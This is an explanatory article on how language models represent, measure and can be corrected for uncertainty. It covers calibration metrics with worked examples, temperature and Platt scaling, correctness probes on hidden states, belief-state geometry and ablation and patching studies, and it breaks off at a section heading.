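# Locating and editing uncertainty representations inside neural networks

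## What it means for a network to be uncertain and well calibrated

A neural network is a program that computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training tunes on examples. Networks write text, label images and answer questions, and they make mistakes at all of these. Research on uncertainty tries to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Some researchers use only the network's output. Others examine the intermediate numbers it computes, because these can predict mistakes that the output doesn't reveal. A few also change these intermediate numbers to try to make the network's confidence more accurate.

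Such mistakes are easy to produce. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT said the letters can mean different things, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

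The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how common this is with a test of factual recall across business, law, health, science and other fields. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. At the start of November 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Later that month, the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A model can know more answers than others and still guess more often when it doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November, at 68%, but was not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

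Part of the explanation is how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues point out that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

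### From a question to a probability

Most language models are transformers, which treat text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For example, a model might be given a question from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, such as "When was the current Dalai Lama born?", followed by the options A. 1935, B. 2000, C. 1965 and D. 1975, and the word "Answer:".

The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a common subject of this research, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model, and each layer does two things. Its attention part brings information from earlier positions into the current one, so that the vector at "Answer:" can take in "Dalai Lama" and the four dates. Its feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately.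 Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and position is called a hidden state, or activation. Because the stream is a sum, experimenters can easily add a vector to it, and later layers will process that vector like any other contribution.

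After the last layer, the output layer turns the hidden state at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D come to 4, 1, 3 and 2 (invented numbers). The softmax function makes probabilities of them by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The four exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4, and they sum to 84.8. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.64 for A, 0.03 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.09 for D. The model answers "A", which is correct. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

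### Four quantities under one name

The 0.64 is the model's output confidence, the probability that its output distribution assigns to its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compute it by keeping only the probabilities of the four answer letters, rescaling them to sum to 1, and taking the largest. For longer answers, the obvious measure is the joint probability of all the tokens, but that shrinks as the answer grows, so Nikas and colleagues adjust the likelihood for length on open questions. The probability is also divided among different wordings of the same answer, such as "1935", "in 1935" and "July 1935", so a low figure may reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than about the date.

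Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A reply of "95%" is generated one token at a time like any other text, and nothing in the architecture ties it to the 0.64. The tone of a reply can also fail to match the model's probabilities. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates when asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers. This variation suggests that the output distribution was spread over many days of the year, which a reader could not have seen from any single reply. Nikas and colleagues found output confidence consistently better calibrated than verbalized confidence in their preliminary experiments, but in earlier comparisons that they cite, the results varied by model and task.

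The correctness signal is information in a model's hidden states that predicts whether its answer is right. It isn't visible in the output, so researchers have to extract it, usually by training a probe (a small classifier or regression) on many hidden states labeled "right" or "wrong". They judge the signal by how well the probe predicts correctness on new questions. The signal can exist without affecting what the model writes. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) gives one reason to expect such a signal. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, which shows which answer leads there. Subramani's idea was that an answer that forms gradually over many layers deserves more trust than one that appears suddenly in the last layer.

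Finally, ambiguity is a property of the question. In "Where is the bank?", "bank" could mean a financial institution or the edge of a river. Without the word "current", the question about the Dalai Lama could refer to any of fourteen people. A model may answer with high confidence under one reading and ignore the others, and missing or incorrect knowledge would not be the cause.

Ambiguity is one source of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the world and which further learning cannot remove. A fair coin toss is a standard example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what a particular model has learned, and more or better training could reduce it. Nikas and colleagues chose to study aleatoric uncertainty because an ambiguous sentence is ambiguous for every model, so they could use one dataset for all of them. Different models lack different facts, so a dataset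 of unknown facts would have to be rebuilt for each model.

Kalai's birthday is a case of epistemic uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated just after pretraining (the first stage, in which it learns to predict text), its error rate on arbitrary facts, which follow from no pattern, must be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times.

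A single probability mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. An output confidence of 0.5 may mean that the question has two plausible readings, or that the model lacks the fact and is choosing between two candidates. It makes sense to ask for clarification in the first case and look up the fact in the second, but rescaling the confidence cannot distinguish them because both have the same value. If anything in the network separates the two cases, it must be somewhere other than the output confidence.

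### Calibration and discrimination

The standard example of calibration is a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. Similarly, when a well-calibrated network gives answers with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% of them are right.

Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale. In a town where it rains on 60% of days, a forecaster who gave a 60% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A network that assigned 0.52 to all its right answers and 0.51 to all its wrong ones would have perfect discrimination, but almost nobody could use those values without recalibrating them.

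Ten invented answers are enough to show how researchers measure both.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

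ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With the three rows as bins, that is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.267, or 0.225. The network is overconfident by about 22 percentage points on average. (The result depends on how one draws the bins, which becomes important when comparing edits.)

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

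Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A right answer at 0.97 adds 0.0009 to the sum, and the wrong answer at 0.97 adds 0.94. The sum over all ten answers is 2.50, so the score is 0.250. Lower is better, and this score is poor because giving every answer a confidence of 0.60, the overall accuracy, would score 0.240. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a change in the score alone does not show which one changed.

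AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Each of the four right answers at 0.97 has a higher confidence than three wrong ones and ties with the fourth, for 3.5 points. The right answer at 0.80 adds 2.5 points and the one at 0.60 adds 1. The total is 17.5 out of 24, which gives an AUROC of 0.73. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

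The order of the confidence values is what separates right answers from wrong ones, but their scale also matters because people act on thresholds. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points, and declining earns nothing. Answering at confidence p then has an expected value of p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Anyone who applied that rule to the ten answers would accept the top seven, five right and two wrong, and score 5 − 6 = −1, which is worse than the zero they would get by declining all ten.

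Real models also fail in this way. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) exactly how their SimpleQA answers would be scored, and tried several scoring rules. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

The same paper gives a short argument that pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. It takes all the texts to which the model assigns more than some threshold probability, multiplies their probabilities by a factor s, and rescales all probabilities so that they still sum to 1. At s = 1, the training loss changes with s at a rate whose size equals the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the data. If there is a gap, some other value of s gives a lower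 loss. So a model that has reached a minimum, and is flexible enough to make this adjustment, has no gap. This is calibration at a single threshold, which is a weaker property than a low ECE, and the argument covers only pretraining.

Calibration in this sense is also compatible with many false statements. A pretrained model that has never seen a certain birthday can spread its probability evenly over the year and pick a day. The answer will almost certainly be wrong, but the model's confidence of 1 in 365 is accurate. Later training is supposed to turn such a model into an assistant that does not invent birthdays. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved assistant should therefore be poorly calibrated as a model of text. Whether its confidence in the answers it does give matches their accuracy is a separate question, and the ten answers illustrate calibration in that second sense.

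### Corrections that leave the network alone

The easiest way to correct miscalibration is to adjust the network's confidence scores after it produces them, which is called post-hoc calibration. This requires held-out questions with known answers and doesn't change the network's weights or hidden states.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

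A T above 1 flattens the distribution, and a T below 1 sharpens it. With T = 2, the logits for the Dalai Lama question become 2, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, and the probability of A drops from 0.64 to 0.46. A still leads, as it would at any temperature, so changing T does not affect the model's accuracy. The practitioner picks the T that gives the best fit on the held-out questions. Adjusting T cannot correct every calibration error, because the probability of the leading option out of four can never fall below 0.25, even on a type of question where the model is right less often than that.

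Platt scaling takes any score s and passes it through a fitted S-shaped curve:

p = sigmoid(a·s + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The score could be a logit, a probe's output or a verbalized percentage. For the ten answers, let s be the log-odds of the raw confidence, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns 0.97, 0.80 and 0.60 into 3.48, 1.39 and 0.41. The best fit is about a = 0.67 and b = −0.95, and the corrected confidences are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.34, almost exactly the accuracies in the table. (Fitting and testing on the same ten answers flatters the method. On new questions the match would be looser.)

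| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.97, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.73 |
| After Platt scaling: 0.80, 0.50, 0.34 | below 0.01 | 0.197 | 0.73 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The threshold rule now works as well. At a penalty of 3, only the top five answers exceed the 75% threshold, and they earn 4 − 3 = +1 point.

The AUROC is unchanged because Platt scaling with a positive a keeps all the answers in their original order. Temperature scaling can change the order of answers to different questions when there are more than two options, but it uses no information about which changes would help. Any curve fitted to the scores gives the one wrong answer among the five at 0.97 the same new score as the four right ones. Other standard methods, such as isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, also use only the single score,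 so they can't separate these answers either.

Some corrections outside the network do bring in new information, but they take more computation. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, showed it both answers, and had it decline if it judged them inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61% of the total. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, rose from 0.43 to 0.52, so wrong answers fell from about 28% of the total to about 9%.

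### Reaching inside

Researchers use four kinds of operation to study or change the inside of a network. In probing, they train a small model to predict some property, such as correctness, from hidden states, without changing how the network runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a reference value such as its average, to show what the network does without it. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Subramani describes an early demonstration on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using a vector that pointed from negative restaurant reviews toward positive ones. At low strength, "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged, and at higher strength it became "the desserts were very tasty". Weight editing changes the parameters themselves, so the new behavior persists without intervention at each run.

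A probe can be useful without changing the network. Subramani uses the term confidence estimator for a separate model that predicts whether another model's output is correct, and a probe can fill that role, with Platt scaling applied to its score. Editing the network therefore has two simpler alternatives: remapping its output confidence, or displaying a probe's score next to the answer. Both leave the model's own words unchanged, including a false "I am 95% sure", and both depend on labeled examples that resemble future questions. This leaves open whether changing the inside of a network achieves anything that correcting its output does not.

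## Reading uncertainty from hidden states with probes

Probes are the main tool for finding a correctness signal. They are easy to train and often predict mistakes well. Working out what a successful probe has detected is much harder, because many other things, such as the difficulty of the question, correlate with whether a model answers correctly.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) counts both among the results that partly settled whether a correctness signal exists. Newer studies mostly examine how the signal is arranged, what it consists of and whether it generalizes to new data.

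### Training a probe

Programming tasks make a good example because anyone can check an answer by running the code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tried to predict, before Qwen3-4B had written any code, whether this small open model would solve a task. The tasks were 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with automatic tests.

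Di Cicco ran the model on each prompt and saved the hidden state at the last token, a vector of 2,560 numbers. At that position, attention can draw on the whole prompt, but the model hasn't started its answer. (Other researchers use the last token of a finished answer, or the position where the model is about to judge that answer.) The model then wrote its program, which was labeled 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it failed. About 40% passed.

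The probe itself was a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, and w contains one weight for each number in h. The formula is Platt scaling with thousands of inputs instead of a single score. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far each hidden state lies along it.

With 2,560 weights and about 355 training tasks, this formula could fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Di Cicco therefore compressed the hidden states, keeping the directions that account for 95% of their variance, and added a penalty on large weights:

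loss = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

If the target is a number, such as the share of 50 attempts that succeed, researchers can use ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus the same kind of penalty.

The last step is to test the probe on questions it has never seen. Picking the layer with the best test score makes the result look better than it is. Di Cicco chose the layer and the penalty using only the training tasks, scored the probe once on the remaining fifth of the tasks, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The average AUROC was 0.881.

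Prompt length alone gave 0.657. To test how much the probe's result depended on length, Di Cicco predicted each of the 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and retrained the probe on what was left. It still reached 0.842. This control removes only the linear effect of length, not the effect of other signs that a problem is hard.

Many published probes are more elaborate, but they may not need to be. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu et al., 2026) compared 19 sets of features under matched conditions. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple linear probes on raw hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat, and adding labeled examples beyond 128 to 256 helped only modestly. Probes trained on a language model's judgments of whether each answer was correct did better than probes trained on labels based on word overlap with a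 reference answer.

### Labels without an answer key

Instead of correctness, a probe can learn to predict how much a model's answers vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation. A researcher samples several answers to one question, groups them by meaning, and computes

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. "1935", "in 1935" and "July 1935" would go into one group, so differences in wording don't count. If eight of ten answers fall into one group and two into another, H is 0.50. It is zero if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

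Measuring semantic entropy by sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Jiatong Han, Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which predict this entropy from hidden states and so need the extra samples only for training. The probes can miss errors that a model makes consistently, because the entropy is zero when the model gives the same false answer ten times.

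In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict a different target. They presented the groups of answers to the same model as a multiple-choice question, and the probe predicted the probability the model gave to its original answer. On Qwen2.5-32B, the probe's Brier score was about as good as that of a probe trained on correctness when the data were familiar, and substantially better when the data were unfamiliar.

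Intermediate layers can also provide a confidence score without any training. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their answers from 0 to 9, applied the output layer to the hidden states of several late layers, averaged the logits and took the expected rating. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, ECE was 0.017, against 0.155 for the best alternative they tried, and AUROC was 0.615 against 0.606. Nearly all of the gain was therefore in how closely confidence matched accuracy, which post-hoc calibration can also improve. The method was hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

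### The Confidence Manifold

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed description of the correctness signal. They studied 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They fed each answer to the model and trained a probe on the hidden state at its last token. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. Probes worked best at the final layer in GPT-2 models, and roughly halfway to three quarters of the way through the larger models.

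Cho and colleagues then tested how many dimensions a probe needs to capture the signal. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with the labels, and trained probes on the first few of these directions. For every model, the probes did best with between 2 and 8 dimensions. Adding more made them worse. For GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. The extra dimensions carried little information about correctness but gave the probe more noise to fit.

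Within this small space, a trained classifier turned out to be unnecessary. It is enough to average the hidden states of the correct answers, average those of the incorrect ones, and see which average a new answer is closer to:

confidence = exp(−d_correct) / (exp(−d_correct) + exp(−d_incorrect))

Here d is the distance to each class's average. This rule came within 0.02 AUROC of the trained probe. Giving each class two or three averages made the results slightly worse, which suggests that right and wrong answers form two clouds of points, one shifted from the other. On GPT-2, averages computed from just 25 labeled examples reached 90% of the AUROC obtained with the full set.

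Three further experiments tested whether the signal does anything in the network:

- For steering, they added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 new questions. The error rate went from 56% to 52% at the strongest positive setting and to 61% at the strongest negative one. Random directions had almost no effect. Across six models, the full swing was between 3 and 10 percentage points.
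- For erasure, they removed the correctness direction from the hidden states of five models, and the AUROC of detection fell to between 0.48 and 0.51.
- Distributed alignment search looks for a subspace in which swapping values between a right and a wrong example flips the predicted correctness. In five models, it worked best with one to five dimensions.

Cho and colleagues say that only the alignment search limits the number of dimensions involved. The erasure result shows that a detector needs this direction, but the experiment measured the detector's AUROC, so it provides little evidence about whether the model needs the direction to answer correctly. Steering changed the answers, but the four-point improvement left most of the errors in place.

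How much probes improve on output-based measures depends heavily on the dataset. On TruthfulQA, probes had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 across four models, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for token entropy, semantic entropy and P(True) (the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked about an answer). The advantage of using hidden states almost disappeared on three more ordinary datasets, where P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B and the distance to the two averages gave 0.91 to 0.97.

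All of these detection results are for answers that the dataset supplied, not answers the models wrote. To help someone decide whether to trust a chatbot's reply, the signal would have to work on answers the model writes itself, and Cho and colleagues leave open whether it does.

### Recognizing hard questions

A probe can achieve a high AUROC even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A probe that detects only which question is harder would give every answer to the easy question the same high score and every answer to the hard question the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it would rank 81 correctly and one backward, and tie on the 18 pairs that come from the same question, for an AUROC of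 0.90.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty, topic and prompt length. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) made this comparison in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* for two larger models, each of which wrote up to ten programs per problem. They trained probes at three positions.

| Where the probe takes the hidden state | Qwen3-Coder-30B, all problems | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same problem | gpt-oss-20b, all problems | gpt-oss-20b, same problem |
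|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Last token of the finished code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| When the model judges the code | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well across problems as one given the program. Most of the AUROC came from predicting which problems the model tends to fail. Di Cicco's 0.881 can only reflect this kind of prediction, since that probe used the prompt alone. For gpt-oss, the hidden states after the code held much information about the particular program.

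Difficulty is still useful to know. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes on the prompt to send each math problem to a suitable model, and matched the accuracy of their best model on one dataset at 70% lower cost. They also found that difficulty for people differs from difficulty for the model. On competition problems with difficulty ratings estimated from students' results, probe predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

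Kirin looked for a signal that appears during reasoning in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. Kirin used the first 48 tokens of each response and excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then. A probe on the hidden states from these tokens predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

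A stricter test used a second set of 1,164 harder questions and added facts about each question, such as the length of the proof, to the baseline. The baseline reached 0.681, the hidden states alone 0.683, and both together 0.734. The 95% interval for the increase over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the increase may be zero. But in 73 pairs where both answers were to the same question, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, which the difficulty of the questions can't explain.

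The visible text might explain it, however. A simple classifier using the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of those pairs correctly. Kirin also noticed that wrong answers usually came sooner, and that the probe did well mainly on pairs where this was so. It may have detected that the model was rushing. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the probe ranked only 53% of same-question pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing. (Steering along probe directions never improved the model's answers, one of several cases in which a good probe was a poor handle.)

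### Correctness or the model's own opinion

Another possibility is that a probe picks up whether the model would endorse an answer. The answers a model endorses are usually correct, so endorsement and correctness are hard to separate in ordinary data. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated them by collecting wrong answers that the model confidently judged correct and right answers that it confidently rejected. Lu tested four models with up to 14 billion parameters on math problems and requests for actors' names.

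Lu first computed the difference-in-means direction between right and wrong answers in one domain and applied it in the other. A direction that tracks correctness should score right answers the model rejected higher than wrong answers it endorsed. The opposite happened for every model in both domains, with a 57% to 87% chance that an endorsed wrong answer scored above a rejected right one.

Next, Lu computed separate directions for judgment and correctness. The judgment direction was the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. The correctness direction was the average difference between right and wrong answers, with endorsed and rejected answers weighted equally. In the new domain, the judgment direction predicted the model's opinion with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC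 of 0.17 to 0.44, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

Lu selected these cases because they are contentious, so the results do not show how often a probe would mislead people in practice. Endorsement also can't explain everything, since the probes worked on TruthfulQA in Cho and colleagues' tests even though the models' own judgments were close to useless. But many of the wrong answers in that dataset are popular misconceptions, and a probe could succeed by learning to recognize them. Cho and colleagues showed that their probe handles reworded answers and does not depend on length, but a probe that recognizes misconceptions could do the same.

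### Moving to a new dataset

If a probe has learned something as general as correctness, it should work on other questions too. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three datasets of science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. The table gives some of the average results. The last column shows results for probes trained on three datasets and tested on the one left out.

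| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested elsewhere | Trained on three datasets, tested on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Probes trained on a single dataset performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on multiple datasets together raised AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for all five instruction-tuned models, but helped little for the GPT-2 family. The instruction-tuned models were also larger, so either size or instruction tuning could explain the difference.

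The signal is present in each dataset, but its direction differs between datasets. On HaluEval, a dataset of questions, passages and answers, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to theirs. (Correctness and verbalized confidence also have nearly perpendicular directions, which matters for steering.) Training a probe on several datasets favors what their directions have in common.

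Campos and colleagues changed the programming language instead, training probes on Python, C++ or Java and testing them on another of the three. For gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC of a probe for program correctness fell from 0.859 to 0.693. The AUROC of the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct barely changed, from 0.696 to 0.691, so the probe lost almost all of its advantage. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.790, still slightly above the 0.755 for the probability of "Yes".

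They also predicted whether the model's verdict on a program was right. Training the probe on a six-dimensional subspace that controls the verdict helped for Qwen3-Coder but not for gpt-oss. Swapping the contents of this subspace between two programs swaps the model's answers. For Qwen3-Coder, the subspace probe scored 0.728 in a new programming language, against 0.668 for a probe on the full hidden state. Every trained verdict predictor for Qwen3-Coder fell below 0.5 when moved from LiveCodeBench to a benchmark of more practical tasks.

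Srey and colleagues saw similar losses across seven question-answering datasets. Probes trained on raw hidden states were among the best on familiar data but lost much of their lead on other datasets. Probes trained on more compressed features, such as the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens or a measure of how widely hidden states vary, kept more of their performance. A probe's score on the dataset it was trained on is therefore a poor guide to its performance on others.

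### When the correct uncertainty is known

Artificial data let researchers calculate exactly how uncertain a model should be, which nobody knows for ordinary questions. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the rules can compute the exact probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. These probabilities together are called the belief state.

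One of their illustrations is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a coin toss between 0 and 1. An observer who starts at a random point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. It could be the fixed 1, with a probability of 1/3, or a coin toss that came up 1, with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 2/3 and 1/3. The general rule is

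new belief = b T(x) / sum of the entries of b T(x)

where b is the old belief and T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from each hidden state to each other one.

After the symbols "01", the observer knows that a coin toss comes next, so the probability of a 0 is 0.5. After "10", it is also 0.5, but because the observer can't tell whether the pattern is about to give its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next symbol will show which. The output probability is the same whether the uncertainty comes from real randomness or from missing information, but the belief state is different.

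To find out whether a transformer also distinguishes such cases, Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the belief state from the residual stream. Their first process has three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about them form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

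A second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched differences in next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that were not needed to predict the next symbol. These distinctions appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, and were missing from the last layer.

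*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that the probability of any future sequence, however long, is a linear function of the belief. This gives a reason for a network to keep beliefs distinct even when they give the same probabilities for the next symbol, since they can give different probabilities for the one after it.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to ordinary language models. The researchers gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly invented, and the models had to infer the rules from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, and controls with shuffled or random beliefs failed. The models were using these beliefs to make predictions, since replacing the belief in the hidden states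 with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse.

For most combinations of model and process, predictions decoded from intermediate layers were more accurate than the model's final output. Because the correct probabilities were known, this is some of the clearest evidence that a network can contain better information about its uncertainty than its output reflects.

Natural text is harder to control. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a model write ordinary text while steering it toward one of eight unrelated features. The active feature changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbor on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and used a probe to predict the beliefs of an ideal observer. The probe reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the active feature 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer. But a probe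 on a second transformer, trained on text in which the feature could jump anywhere on the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of what the first probe recovered therefore came from recognizing the current feature in the words, and only the remaining 0.08 of R² can reflect the ring structure the first transformer had learned.

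## Finding the neurons, layers and circuits that set confidence

A probe can detect information about confidence in a hidden state even if the rest of the network doesn't use that information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence in each answer. Linear probes could predict the rating from the hidden states at many positions in the prompt, but changing the hidden state at some of those positions had no effect on the rating.

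Ablation and activation patching test what the network uses. If ablating a component changes the stated confidence, the component played some part in producing it. But setting an early layer's output to zero can leave a model unable to write coherent text, which reveals little about confidence. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts disrupts the model less because it removes only what was specific to one prompt.

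Patching tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behavior. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt. In the corrupted run, researchers damage part of the input, for example by replacing the answer's vectors with averages. In the patched run, they keep the damage but copy one activation from the clean run. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.55 in the patched run. The copied activation has then restored half of the difference:

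recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5

With both methods, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. An ablation may have no effect because other components make up for the loss, and a patch may fail because the information takes several routes at once. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) blanked out the name in a question about Google Street View. Restoring any one word of the name had little effect, even though the model needed the name to answer.

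### Neurons that flatten the output distribution

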